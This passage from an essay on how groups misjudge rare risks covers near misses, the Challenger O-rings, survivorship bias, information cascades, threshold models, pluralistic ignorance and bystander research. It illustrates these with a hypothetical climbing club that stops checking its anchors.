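Researchers disagree about how much of this is psychological. Fox and Hadar suggested that the cause was sampling error, because people who take small samples tend not to see rare events (cited in Barron and Ursino, 2013, *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*). On that view, the remedy is more data, such as a shared accident register. But in other experiments, people were told the odds and then chose repeatedly, seeing the result each time. Given a choice between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20, they mostly preferred the certain loss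 at first, then switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds. Sampling error cannot explain the switch, since they knew the odds throughout. All these experiments used small sums of money, so people may be slower to forget a danger to their lives.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. It should correct the impression of safety that a clean record gives, because it reveals a danger. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether it does. They asked people to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager who had escaped by luck about as highly as the one who had succeeded, and much higher than the one who had failed. In a second experiment, everyone received the same data on failures, but those who also read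 a paragraph about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risky option.

Surviving a hazard is weak evidence that one can survive it, so some reassurance would be rational. But both groups already had the failure data, so the extra paragraph should have made little difference.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took more risk, while those who saw a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Suppose a bolt shifts under a climber's weight but holds. One member of the club concludes that even a loose bolt will hold a fall, and another that the next loose bolt may not. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace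 safety specialists, reports that the reassuring interpretation is much more common. Most people have never had a serious accident, so a near miss looks to them like a false alarm.

Thiokol's managers chose the reassuring interpretation of the O-ring erosion when they relied on the rings' threefold margin against it, which NASA called a safety factor. Feynman compared the eroded rings to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load. Engineers build a bridge to carry three times its expected load to allow for surprises. If a beam cracks under the expected load, the design has failed, and nobody can be sure that the next crack will also stop a third of the way through.

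Feynman also explained why near misses are so informative. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been one in 100,000, NASA would have seen almost nothing but perfect flights. A higher risk would cause troubles and near failures before anyone died, and NASA had seen plenty of both. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If a dangerous joint is five times as likely as a safe one to come back scorched, a single scorched ring multiplies the odds of danger by five, while twenty-four flights without an explosion multiply them by only 0.79.

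### Trimming the margin

In many organisations, a run of successes increases the risk because people respond by cutting back on safety. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, call this fine-tuning. An engineer adds a safety margin for problems nobody has thought of. After repeated successes, a manager who has to save time or money trims the margin because it seems unnecessary. If the next trials also succeed, the smaller margin becomes normal, and someone looks for another saving. Each person is trying to learn from experience, but Starbuck and Milliken conclude that fine-tuning makes success less likely and continues until there is a serious failure.

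Suppose a group starts with a risk of one in 1,000 per trial and, after every 24 successes, makes a saving that doubles the risk. It has a 47 per cent chance of getting through 120 trials without a failure. If it does, and makes the next saving, the following trial carries a risk of 3.2 per cent, 32 times the starting risk. Dividing three by 120 would put the risk below 2.5 per cent, which is too low because the successes came from safer versions of the practice.

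Feynman found a real example in the shuttle's main engines, which did not contribute to the accident. NASA originally used the same rule as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which let an engine run for half as long as two sample engines had each run without failing. Inspectors then found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The FAA counted a crack as a failure, so under the original rule the limit should have been about half that time, but NASA set it at the full 1,375 seconds.

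Officials defended the new limit of 1,375 seconds by pointing out that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. The limit looked cautious because it was less than half that time. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Officials also didn't know whether cracks started as late as 1,375 seconds, because the previous inspection had been at 1,100. Later tests found some at 1,150.

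Finally, officials argued that only a blade that broke completely, not one that cracked, should count as a failure. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He granted that they might be right, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, and three engines had run for long periods with cracked blades that did not break. But the new definition erased the earlier failures from the record even though the blades were no stronger.

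### The failures nobody sees

People considering a practice often look at how it has worked for others. The cases they see are usually a biased sample, so they may miss the rare events that a larger sample would otherwise include. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, points out that the organisations people can observe are the survivors, and that books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. A risky practice that makes no difference to average performance can therefore look like a cause of success.

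Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn a profit of 10, and there are 100 bold firms, 50 of which earn 20 and 50 of which earn nothing. Both groups average 10. The firms that earn nothing close down. A business writer who visits only the surviving firms finds 100 cautious ones earning 10 and 50 bold ones earning 20, so the writer recommends taking the bold approach.

The same thing can happen with accidents even if no organisation closes. The thirty climbing clubs from the start of this report each make 200 unchecked climbs a year, with a one-in-2,000 chance of a death on each climb. After five years, about 12 of the clubs will have had at least one death. If every club brings back the check after its first death, only the 18 or so clubs that have had no deaths will still be climbing without it, and a newcomer who asks only those clubs will hear of none.

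Having the missing records would not entirely solve the problem. Denrell told Krakovsky (2004) that people describe the same decision as visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly. He also recalled a seminar speaker praising entrepreneurs for persisting through early failures and winning support from sceptics, and thinking that people would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

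### When a clean record is good evidence

Someone who has done something safely 10,000 times still has evidence about its risk that a worried newcomer lacks. By the three-over-n rule, that record puts the risk below about one in 3,300. To show that climbing without the check causes fewer than one death per 2,000 climbs, Ana's club would need about 6,000 climbs without a death. That would take one club thirty years, but thirty clubs could do it in one year if they all counted their climbs and reported every death, including clubs that later changed their practice.

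Past successes are evidence about the next trial only to the extent that the next trial resembles them. When people fine-tune a practice, they lose that resemblance because they change the practice itself. A change in conditions can have the same effect, as the cold did on the morning of Challenger's launch. Similarly, an AI developer's years of deployment without a disaster are weaker evidence about its next model if each new model can do things the earlier ones could not.

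A small trial can also miss a risk that harms many people once a product is widely used. If a product harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 100 users has a 99 per cent chance of finding no harm, but a release to a million users will harm about 100 of them. Similarly, a complex machine can be risky even when every part has an excellent record. The 1988 Los Angeles Times article cited a count of 1,232 shuttle parts that could each end a mission by breaking. If each part had a one in 100,000 chance of breaking on a flight, the chance of disaster would be 1.22 per cent, or more than one flight in a hundred.

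Airlines come closest to meeting all these conditions, because they make tens of millions of similar flights a year and a crash is hard to hide. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) puts the rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation at around one in 10 million. More than 5 per cent of orbital launches still fail, and the paper finds that this rate has not improved significantly in fifty years.

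### Do organisations learn from failure instead?

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn*, studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and related the result of each launch to the organisation's number of past successes and failures. Organisations with more past failures were more likely to succeed on their next launch. Madsen and Desai concluded that organisations learn more from failures than from successes, and that they forget what they learned from failures more slowly. In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai advises leaders to examine small failures and near misses rather than wait for a big failure.

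The statistical method behind this result is seriously flawed because it can indicate learning where none occurred. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, generated 1,000 random outcomes with a constant 1 per cent chance of failure, so no learning could have taken place. They then applied the usual method, which predicts each outcome from the running totals of successes and failures. They still got a statistically significant result for learning from failure, and usually got one again when they repeated the exercise with new random data.

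This happens partly because the running total of failures divides the data into stretches, each starting just after one failure and ending with the next. The only failure in a stretch comes at the end, when the total of successes is highest. The method therefore treats accumulated successes as a cause of failure. Because the true failure rate never changes, it has to offset this by treating accumulated failures as protective.

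Using a better method on liver transplants, Bennett and Snyder found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failures. They did not reanalyse the rocket data, so they have not shown that Madsen and Desai were wrong. Their result is consistent with what researchers have seen inside organisations. Bennett and Snyder quote Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually answered 2 to 5 per cent, but said that 70 to 90 per cent were treated as blameworthy, and Edmondson thinks many failures go unreported as a result. The committee quoted in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026) agreed that the qualitative studies are more informative on this question than the large statistical ones. The failure rate of orbital launches has not changed, which also gives little support to the idea that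 the industry learns from its failures, although new companies with untested rockets may be hiding improvement by the older ones.

People can learn from failures by studying each one closely. Feynman counted 16 serious failures of the shuttle's main engines in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had built special rigs to investigate the faults and had apparently fixed many of them.

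The programmers of the shuttle's computers looked for errors before they could affect a flight. A separate group tested every new version of the software as a suspicious customer would. If the testers found an error, the programmers treated it as very serious and traced how it had arisen, even though no shuttle had been in danger. The testers had found such errors only about six times in the history of the programme. Feynman saw no sign there of the slipping standards he had found in the boosters and engines. But managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, which they thought unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman said that NASA must resist the idea, because even a small change to one part of a program could cause errors in another. To save money, he advised, NASA should ask for fewer changes.

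## How the number of people already doing it persuades others

People who have done something risky many times can at least point to their own record. Newcomers have no record, but they can see how many others are doing it. Psychologists first measured the influence of such numbers with a task so easy that other people's answers should not have mattered.

### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch devised the line-matching task that Deutsch and Gerard later adapted. In the 1950s he put one student in a room with six to eight accomplices and had everyone answer aloud. On some trials the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer, and the student, who spoke near the end, had to contradict them or go along. *The power of social influence*, a 2023 replication by Franzen and Mader, reports that Asch's 123 students went along on 36.8 per cent of those trials. The average in 44 later studies that closely followed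 his design was 25 per cent.

Franzen and Mader tested 210 people at the University of Bern, with five accomplices in each group. Participants who received only a flat fee gave the wrong answer on 33 per cent of the trials where the accomplices answered wrongly, and almost never when the accomplices were right. Others earned an extra Swiss franc for every correct answer, and their error rate was 25 per cent. A franc is a small reward, and a larger one might have reduced the error rate further.

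Money may have the opposite effect when the task is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment in which 90 people answered eyewitness questions alongside two accomplices who were always wrong. A $20 prize for the most accurate participants roughly halved conformity on easy questions but increased it on hard ones. The sample was small and other studies conflict, but the result makes sense, because people who badly want to be right but can't tell what is right have good reason to look at what others chose. It is hard to judge whether an anchor will fail once in 2,000 climbs, so telling climbers that their lives depend on the answer could make them copy one another more.

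In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch also reported that students made only a quarter as many errors when one accomplice gave the correct answer. Even an accomplice who gave a different wrong answer from the majority made students more independent, which means that much of the pressure came from unanimity. A warner may therefore help doubters to speak even without persuading anyone. But Asch's students could see the correct answer and needed only the courage to say it, while an ally gives people who can't see the answer only another opinion to consider.

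### Skiers who met other skiers

Ian McCammon looked for similar effects in avalanche accidents. A friend of his, an experienced skier, had died in an avalanche on a familiar route on a day when the danger was high. Ten minutes earlier, the friend's group had met another group heading for the same pass. The two groups had discussed the conditions and agreed that they would be safe if they chose their route carefully.

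McCammon (2004), in *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, reviewed the records of 715 accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003. For each party, he counted how many of seven danger signs had been present, such as heavy new snow, other recent avalanches nearby or an official warning for the region. Almost three-quarters of the accidents involved three or more signs. Among parties whose training was recorded, over 40 per cent included someone with formal avalanche training, and these parties had faced about as many danger signs as the untrained ones.

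The 211 parties known to have met other people before the accident had carried on despite significantly more danger signs than the 97 parties known to have met nobody. Trained parties accounted for the increase. Among untrained parties, those that had met others faced slightly fewer signs than those that had not, although that difference could more easily be due to chance.

McCammon's earlier analysis of 598 accidents, *Evidence of Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (2002), listed social proof among the influences on the victims. PisteHors' *Heuristic Traps*, a guide for skiers, summarises this finding as applying to groups that saw others like themselves on a slope. By 2004 McCammon instead explained the effect of other people's presence as social facilitation, in which confident people tend to take more risks with their skills when others are around, and unconfident people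 tend to take fewer. This fits the data better, because if skiers had been treating other parties as evidence of safety, the untrained, who knew the least, should have relied on them most.

Another of McCammon's comparisons fits poorly with simple copying. Among parties that had met others, those heading for untouched snow had ignored more danger signs than those heading for slopes that already had tracks. He explains this by suggesting that they were competing to get to the fresh snow first.

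In *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education* (2020), Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues object that accident records leave out everyone who came home safely. If 99 per cent of skiers use the same rule of thumb, it will turn up in nearly every accident whether or not it does any harm. The missing cases alone could produce McCammon's result. He accepts that popular slopes may be somewhat safer because skiers pack down the snow. If so, it takes worse conditions to set off an avalanche there, and accidents on those slopes will involve more danger signs even if meeting people affects nobody's judgement. McCammon claims only a correlation, which is all his data support. They do show that training and obvious danger signs often failed to stop people, in company or alone.

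### How sensible copying goes wrong

A group can go wrong even when every member reasons correctly, unlike Asch's students and McCammon's skiers, who had little excuse for ignoring what was in front of them. In 1992, economists independently published two models of how this happens, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

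Suppose the climbing clubs at the cliff decide one after another whether to drop the anchor check. Before any club inspects its anchors, dropping the check is as likely to be safe as dangerous. Each club inspects its own anchors and reaches a private conclusion, which is right with probability q = 0.7. It can see what the earlier clubs did but not what they found. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the club tosses a coin to decide. Suppose dropping the check is in fact dangerous.

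1. The first club has only its own findings, so it follows them. It has a 70 per cent chance of keeping the check and a 30 per cent chance of dropping it.
2. The second club can work out what the first one found from what it did. If its own findings agree, it does the same. If they disagree, the two cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose the first club dropped the check. The second will also drop it if its own findings are misleading (30 per cent), or if they are right but the coin goes the wrong way (half of 70 per cent), which makes 65 per cent in total.
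3. If both earlier clubs have dropped the check, the third drops it too, even if its own findings point to danger. Two clubs in a row would drop the check 59.5 per cent of the time if that were safe and 19.5 per cent of the time if it were dangerous, so their choices favour safety by about 3 to 1. The third club's own findings favour danger by 7 to 3. Putting the two together still leaves odds of about 1.3 to 1 that dropping the check is safe.

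The fourth club learns nothing from the third, which would have dropped the check whatever it found. The fourth therefore faces the same odds and also drops the check, as does every club after it, in what is called an information cascade. If the first two clubs had both kept the check, the others would have kept it for the same reason. If only one of the first two had kept it, their choices would have cancelled out, and the third club would have been in the first club's position.

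The first two clubs both drop the check with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and both keep it with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. They split with the remaining probability of 0.21, and the process then starts again with the same chances. The share of groups that wrongly settle on dropping the check is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7 per cent. For any q, this share is (1 − q)(2 − q) / [2(1 − q + q²)].

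So about a quarter of groups settle on the dangerous practice even though no one reasoned badly. The table compares this with what would happen if each club ignored the others, or if thirty clubs shared their findings and followed the majority.

| Accuracy of each club's findings | Wrong if it decides alone | Wrong in a cascade | Wrong if thirty clubs share findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 14% |
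| 70% | 30% | 25% | 1% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 0.01% |

A club does slightly better by copying than by deciding alone, so it has no reason to stop copying. But once a cascade begins, nobody can learn from later clubs' findings, because those findings no longer affect what the clubs do. Cascades begin quickly. With q at 0.7, only about one group in 2,400 would still not be in a cascade after ten clubs.

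Much therefore depends on who chooses first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, cites experiments in which people downloaded songs from several separate online markets and could see what others had chosen. A song's popularity in one market was a poor guide to its popularity in another. The survey also cites research on transplant patients who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

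The danger is greater if the most respected member goes first. If the first club's findings are even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second club should copy it instead of tossing a coin, and the whole group then relies on one inspection. According to the survey, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following senior ones.

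Stubborn people can help too. If the second club always follows its own findings instead of tossing a coin, the share of groups that go wrong falls from 25 to 19 per cent. This is because the others can now work out what the second club found from its choice, even though the club is no more accurate than before.

### Why one warning ought to be enough

A cascade contains only the information from the choices that started it, however many clubs have joined. The odds that dropping the check is safe are still about 3 to 1 for the thirtieth club, as they were for the third.

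Suppose Ana publishes an inspection, no more reliable than any single club's, which points to danger. That lowers the odds that dropping the check is safe to 1.3 to 1. The next club whose own findings also point to danger will put the chance that it is safe at 36 per cent, and will keep the check. Clubs with reassuring findings will still drop it, but every club is again acting on what it finds at its own anchors, so others can learn from its choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private information can break a cascade, "even if millions subsequently imitated".

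They also calculated what happens when public information arrives from time to time. If each person's private signal is right 75 per cent of the time, the thousandth person in line has an 81 per cent chance of being in a correct cascade. This rises to 86 per cent if an average of one piece of public information comes out along the way, and to 98 per cent if the average is ten. Each piece has to be a new, independent finding, because repeating the same warning adds nothing.

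Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a New Mexico village where 84 farmers grew maize. None planted a new hybrid in 1945, but 60 per cent did in 1947 because it yielded three times as much. By 1949 only 3 per cent were growing it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

Cascades can also lead to too much caution. If Ana speaks before any club has chosen, and her evidence is slightly better than theirs, the first club will follow her, and so will the rest. If she is wrong, they will all waste ten minutes on every anchor, and no club's choice will reveal what it found. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggest that sketchy early reports about health may do more harm than good.

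### Counting the same evidence many times

Many practices survive dozens of warnings, even though one warning can break a cascade. One explanation is that people do not realise how little information a crowd's choices contain. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) consider 100 diners who choose the same restaurant one after another. In a simple cascade, their choices reveal only two diners' worth of private information in the restaurant's favour. A naive observer assumes that each diner chose independently, and so treats the choices as 100 diners' worth of information.

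When people treat everyone who adopts a practice as independent evidence that it is safe, each new adopter increases the evidence needed to stop it. A naive climbing club that sees ten clubs without the check counts them as ten separate inspections, each favouring safety by 7 to 3. It multiplies these to get odds of about 4,800 to 1 that skipping the check is safe, although the correct odds are about 3 to 1. Ana's inspection, which would have broken the cascade, lowers the naive club's odds only to about 2,050 to 1. She would need ten such inspections to bring the odds back to even, and thirty once thirty clubs had dropped the check.

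In Eyster and Rabin's main model, people have a much better chance of finding the truth because each person's action reveals exactly how confident they are. Fully rational people would eventually learn the right answer, but naive people may not, because they count the earliest evidence repeatedly. The third person counts the first person's evidence twice, since it also influenced the second person. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. In simulations, 11 per cent of groups became completely confident in the wrong answer. Dasaratha and He (2017) extended the analysis to networks in which people see only some of the others. They found that on almost all networks, a few influential people who act early can lead naive followers to the wrong choice.

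Naive observers do not count the same information repeatedly when they know everyone shares it. If every club dropped the check after reading the same manufacturer's leaflet, and everyone knows this, even a naive newcomer will count the leaflet only once. So someone trying to warn thirty clubs may achieve more by finding out why each one stopped checking than by inspecting more anchors. If twenty-eight say they followed the others, the apparent consensus of thirty rests on the judgement of two.

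People sometimes copy others because of social pressure or competition rather than evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this kind of conformity becomes harder to break as more people join, because each newcomer adds to the pressure on the rest. New information about anchors does not relieve that pressure.

People can usually see who has adopted a practice but not who considered it and decided against it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, participants knew how many people before them had invested but not how many had declined. Some participants declined to invest despite encouraging private information, which should not happen according to the theory. So hiding the refusals does not always make a practice look popular. Perhaps people also draw conclusions when they see fewer adopters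 than they expected.

### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the first well-known test of the cascade model, published in 1997. Participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each privately drew one ball, which indicated the correct urn two times out of three, and then announced a guess to everyone else. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

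Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments of this type and found that people follow others too little. When copying was the better choice, participants did it less than half the time. A perfectly rational player abandons private information as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds of its being wrong were above 2 to 1. Some economists dispute the size of this gap because Weizsäcker estimated from the data some odds that the experimenters had fixed and announced in advance.

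By Weizsäcker's figure, the average participant in the third club's position would have kept the check, because the odds against the club's own findings were only 1.3 to 1. Real people therefore seem less likely than those in the model to start a cascade after just two choices, and their stubbornness helps those who come later.

People who give too little weight to the choices of two predecessors may still give too much to those of ten. Eyster and Rabin cite experiments by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which longer cascades were more stable, which should not happen if people understood that later choices in a cascade add no information. Kübler and Weizsäcker also found more participants who resembled naive observers than any other type they considered. The evidence is not conclusive, because in most of these experiments a naive player and a rational one would make the same choices, and Eyster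 and Rabin admit that their purely naive player is an extreme case.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. The model works whatever people's reasons for joining are. Someone might have a threshold of 20 because 20 climbers look like good evidence, or because nobody can punish 20 people at once.

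Suppose each of 100 climbers will skip a safety check once a certain number of others have skipped it. That number is the climber's threshold, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The climber with threshold 0 skips the check first, and the climber with threshold 1 follows. Those two are enough for the climber with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 skip it.

Now suppose the climber with threshold 10 always refuses to join. The ten climbers with thresholds 0 to 9 still skip the check, but the next one in line needs to see eleven others skip it and sees only ten. That one refusal stops the practice from spreading, and 90 climbers keep checking their anchors. An outsider might think this group much more careful than the first, although 99 of its 100 members are the same. Granovetter, writing about riots, concluded that two crowds with almost identical members can behave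 completely differently, so one cannot infer what most people want from what the crowd does.

The same refusal can also fail to stop the practice from spreading. Suppose there are 200 climbers, two at each threshold from 0 to 99. If one of the pair with threshold 10 refuses, enough others still skip the check for the pair with threshold 11 to skip it too, and eventually 199 of the 200 do. One refusal stopped the spread in the smaller group because each climber there needed exactly one more person to skip the check first.

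A group with several people ready to join at each stage can still stop a practice, but the longer it waits, the more people have to refuse. Among the 200 climbers, two refusals are enough if they come from the pair who would have started. To hold the practice to ten people, 12 of the 22 climbers with thresholds of 10 or less would have to refuse, and to hold it to fifty, 52 of the 102 with thresholds of 50 or less would have to refuse.

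Whether a refusal stops a practice also depends on who refuses. The people most likely to object to skipping a safety check are cautious and would have been among the last to join anyway. If the climber with a threshold of 99 refuses in the group of 100, the other 99 still skip the check. The refusals that stop a practice come from people who were nearly willing to take part. Someone like Ana may do more good by persuading one such person early than by publicly refusing again herself.

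The model assumes that everyone can see everyone else, that nobody changes their mind, and that nobody stops once they have started. Thresholds are also very hard to measure. A climber who joins after ten others may have been willing to join after three but away that week. So the model can explain how one refusal could make a large difference, but a warner can rarely use it to predict whether a refusal will do so in a particular group.

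### Hidden doubts

Some people take part in a practice even though they would rather not. The economist Timur Kuran modelled such people in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. In his model, people hide their private preference when revealing it would be dangerous or embarrassing, and express a different one in public. Each person has a threshold for speaking out, which is the number of others who must do so first.

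A hypothetical climbing club of ten has dropped the check, and only Ana objects openly. Two members would join her if they saw two people objecting, and six more would join at three, four, five, six, seven and eight objectors respectively. The last member actually prefers to climb without the check. Because Ana objects alone, all nine others seem to disagree with her. Then one of the two members who were waiting for two objectors has a bad scare on a loose anchor and decides that one is enough. With two people now objecting, the other member who was waiting for two joins, then the one who was waiting for three, and so on until nine of the ten are objecting.

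Only one member has changed their mind, and only slightly. Before that, every member except Ana could have taken the general silence for approval, a mistake called pluralistic ignorance. A secret ballot might have revealed the doubts at any time, but a show of hands would not have, because each doubter would have been waiting for the others to go first.

Kuran's model gives a warner some reason to persist, since an apparently hopeless campaign may be one person short of success. But the warner can't tell whether it is, because a club where nobody has any doubts looks the same from outside. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that in Kuran's model a small change can transform behaviour only under particular conditions. In the climbing example, the thresholds have to form an almost unbroken sequence. If nobody had been waiting for three or four objectors, the new objections would have stopped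 at three people. An information cascade is fragile even without such conditions, because it always rests on little evidence.

Hidden preferences can also help a risky practice spread. In a club that still checks every anchor, some members may be tired of checking and do it only because everyone else does. When a few of them stop, the others find out that they were not the only ones who were tired of it.

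### When the objectors leave

People who object to a practice and cannot stop it often leave. Their leaving can spread the practice further, even if nobody who stays changes their mind.

Suppose a club has 20 members. Eight skip the anchor check whatever others do, seven would skip it if at least half the club did, and five will never skip it. The first eight make up 40 per cent of the club, which is too few to bring in the seven, so the practice spreads no further. Then the five objectors resign in protest. The same eight now make up 53 per cent of a club of 15, so the other seven join them and nobody left in the club checks anchors.

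The first three resignations alone would have made no difference, since eight out of 17 is 47 per cent. The fourth brings the share to exactly half, eight out of 16. Each objector might reasonably have thought that their own resignation could do no harm.

The club has also lost its dissenters, so a member who doubts a particular anchor no longer has an ally at the cliff. New members see fifteen experienced climbers who all skip the check, and see no sign that a quarter of the club left over it. The people who fill the empty places will probably like climbing that way.

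The example works because the seven waiting members are waiting for half the club to join in. If they were waiting for ten people instead, the resignations would have had no effect on them. Leaving can also be a warning, because five people who give up their club and their climbing partners show that they are serious more convincingly than words alone would. If they publish their reasons, members who had only been copying others may look at the anchors again. They could also start a club that keeps the check, which would give people who dislike the practice somewhere to go.

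Asch ran a small test of what happens when a student loses an ally. In some sessions, the accomplice who had been answering correctly joined the majority halfway through, and the student then made about as many errors as students who had never had an ally. In others, the accomplice left the room, saying he had an appointment, and errors rose by less. The students had last heard him disagreeing with the majority, and they kept some of the courage he had given them.

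## What happens to a warning inside a group

Before anyone can object to a practice or resign over it, someone has to notice a danger and say so. The others then have to understand the warning and give it the right weight. Because disasters are rare, the person who gave the warning may have to stay credible for years before events show whether they were right. A warning can fail at any of these stages, and the person who gave it often can't tell which.

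### Smoke in the waiting room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a waiting room, then piped in smoke through a vent. According to a Macmillan textbook, 75 per cent of the students who were alone told the experimenter. Other students sat with two people working with the researchers, who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires. According to an account quoted by Grace (2021), 10 per cent of these students reported the smoke. When all three people in the room were real participants, five of the eight groups never reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

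If each person in a group of three had been 75 per cent likely to report the smoke whatever the others did, at least one person would have reported it in 98 per cent of groups. Someone actually reported it in three groups in eight, which is about what one would expect if each person's chance had fallen to 15 per cent.

Latané and Darley thought that people saw the others looking calm and concluded that there was no danger. Those who stayed in the room tended to say that it probably wasn't smoke. Grace tentatively accepts another possibility, that people act calm because they don't want to look frightened, and the others mistake this for a real opinion. Either way, three worried people can reassure one another without speaking.

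Later research supports the basic finding. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, cite a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results and found a moderate effect in the same direction, which was weaker when people could see the situation was dangerous.

In footage of real street fights, by contrast, most bystanders did nothing, but so many were present that somebody usually stepped in. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I Be Helped?*, studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, with an average of 16 bystanders. At least one bystander tried to calm things down in 91 per cent of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds of this by about 10 per cent.

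This is encouraging, since one person is enough to raise a warning. But an anchor that fails once in 2,000 climbs is harder to recognise as a danger than a fight is. It is more like the first wisp of smoke, which people can easily mistake for steam.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to argue that people will not act on the danger from advanced AI until some event makes it respectable to be afraid, and that no such event will come. Grace disagrees. She thinks the presence of others delays a group's response but doesn't prevent it, and that groups usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because it lasted only minutes and the participants were strangers who had no chance to discuss it later.

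### Doubts that people keep to themselves

Members of a lasting group do have that chance, yet they may stay silent for years because each takes the others' silence for approval. This mistake is called pluralistic ignorance, and some of the best evidence for it comes from research on student drinking. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller in which students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than both their friends and the average student. On average, students cannot be less comfortable than the average student, so they were misjudging one another. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with each other.

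In an earlier survey, students chose from five statements about drinking. Fewer than 20 per cent picked one of the two most permissive statements as their own view, but over 60 per cent picked one of those two as the general view on campus. Some of this gap may arise because people like to think they are more sensible than their peers.

To find out whether the misperception affects behaviour, Schroeder and Prentice randomly assigned new students at Princeton to one of two discussions about alcohol. One group learned how badly students misjudge each other's views, and the other talked about making responsible decisions. Four to six months later, those who had learned about the misperception reported drinking significantly less. They may have under-reported, because nobody measured what they actually drank. But the comparison group had also received sensible advice, without being told that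 other students shared their doubts.

Private doubts may also fade. Prentice and Miller found that over time, male students changed their own views to match what they wrongly believed everyone else thought. If a club waits too long to ask its members what they privately think, they may have come to approve of the practice.

Employees also have to decide whether it is their place to speak. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of the beliefs that people take for granted about this, beginning with interviews at a large corporation. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists five beliefs that help to explain silence:

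- The boss identifies with the way things are done now, and will take criticism of it personally.
- One needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for the person who does it.

People who hold these beliefs can stay silent without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes such beliefs as something employees absorb over time from dealing with authority. If so, someone who learned them under a bad manager may stay silent under one who would welcome the news.

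A strong relationship between an employee and their manager may not make the employee raise more concerns or the manager listen more readily. Researchers quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* expected both effects but found neither.

The belief about solid data is especially harmful when a danger is rare. The first person to notice a problem usually has only one or two observations, as Boisjoly did, and may need permission and money from the boss to collect more.

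### Facts that only one person knows

Even in an open discussion, people tend to talk about what they all know already. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) demonstrated this with 228 students, who met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. The researchers wrote 16 facts about each candidate and gave candidate A twice as many good points as B or C. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read a misleading selection, but the group together had all the facts. The table shows the good and bad points a member read about A and B in one version of the experiment.

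| What each member read | Good points of A | Bad points of A | Good points of B | Bad points of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A selection | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

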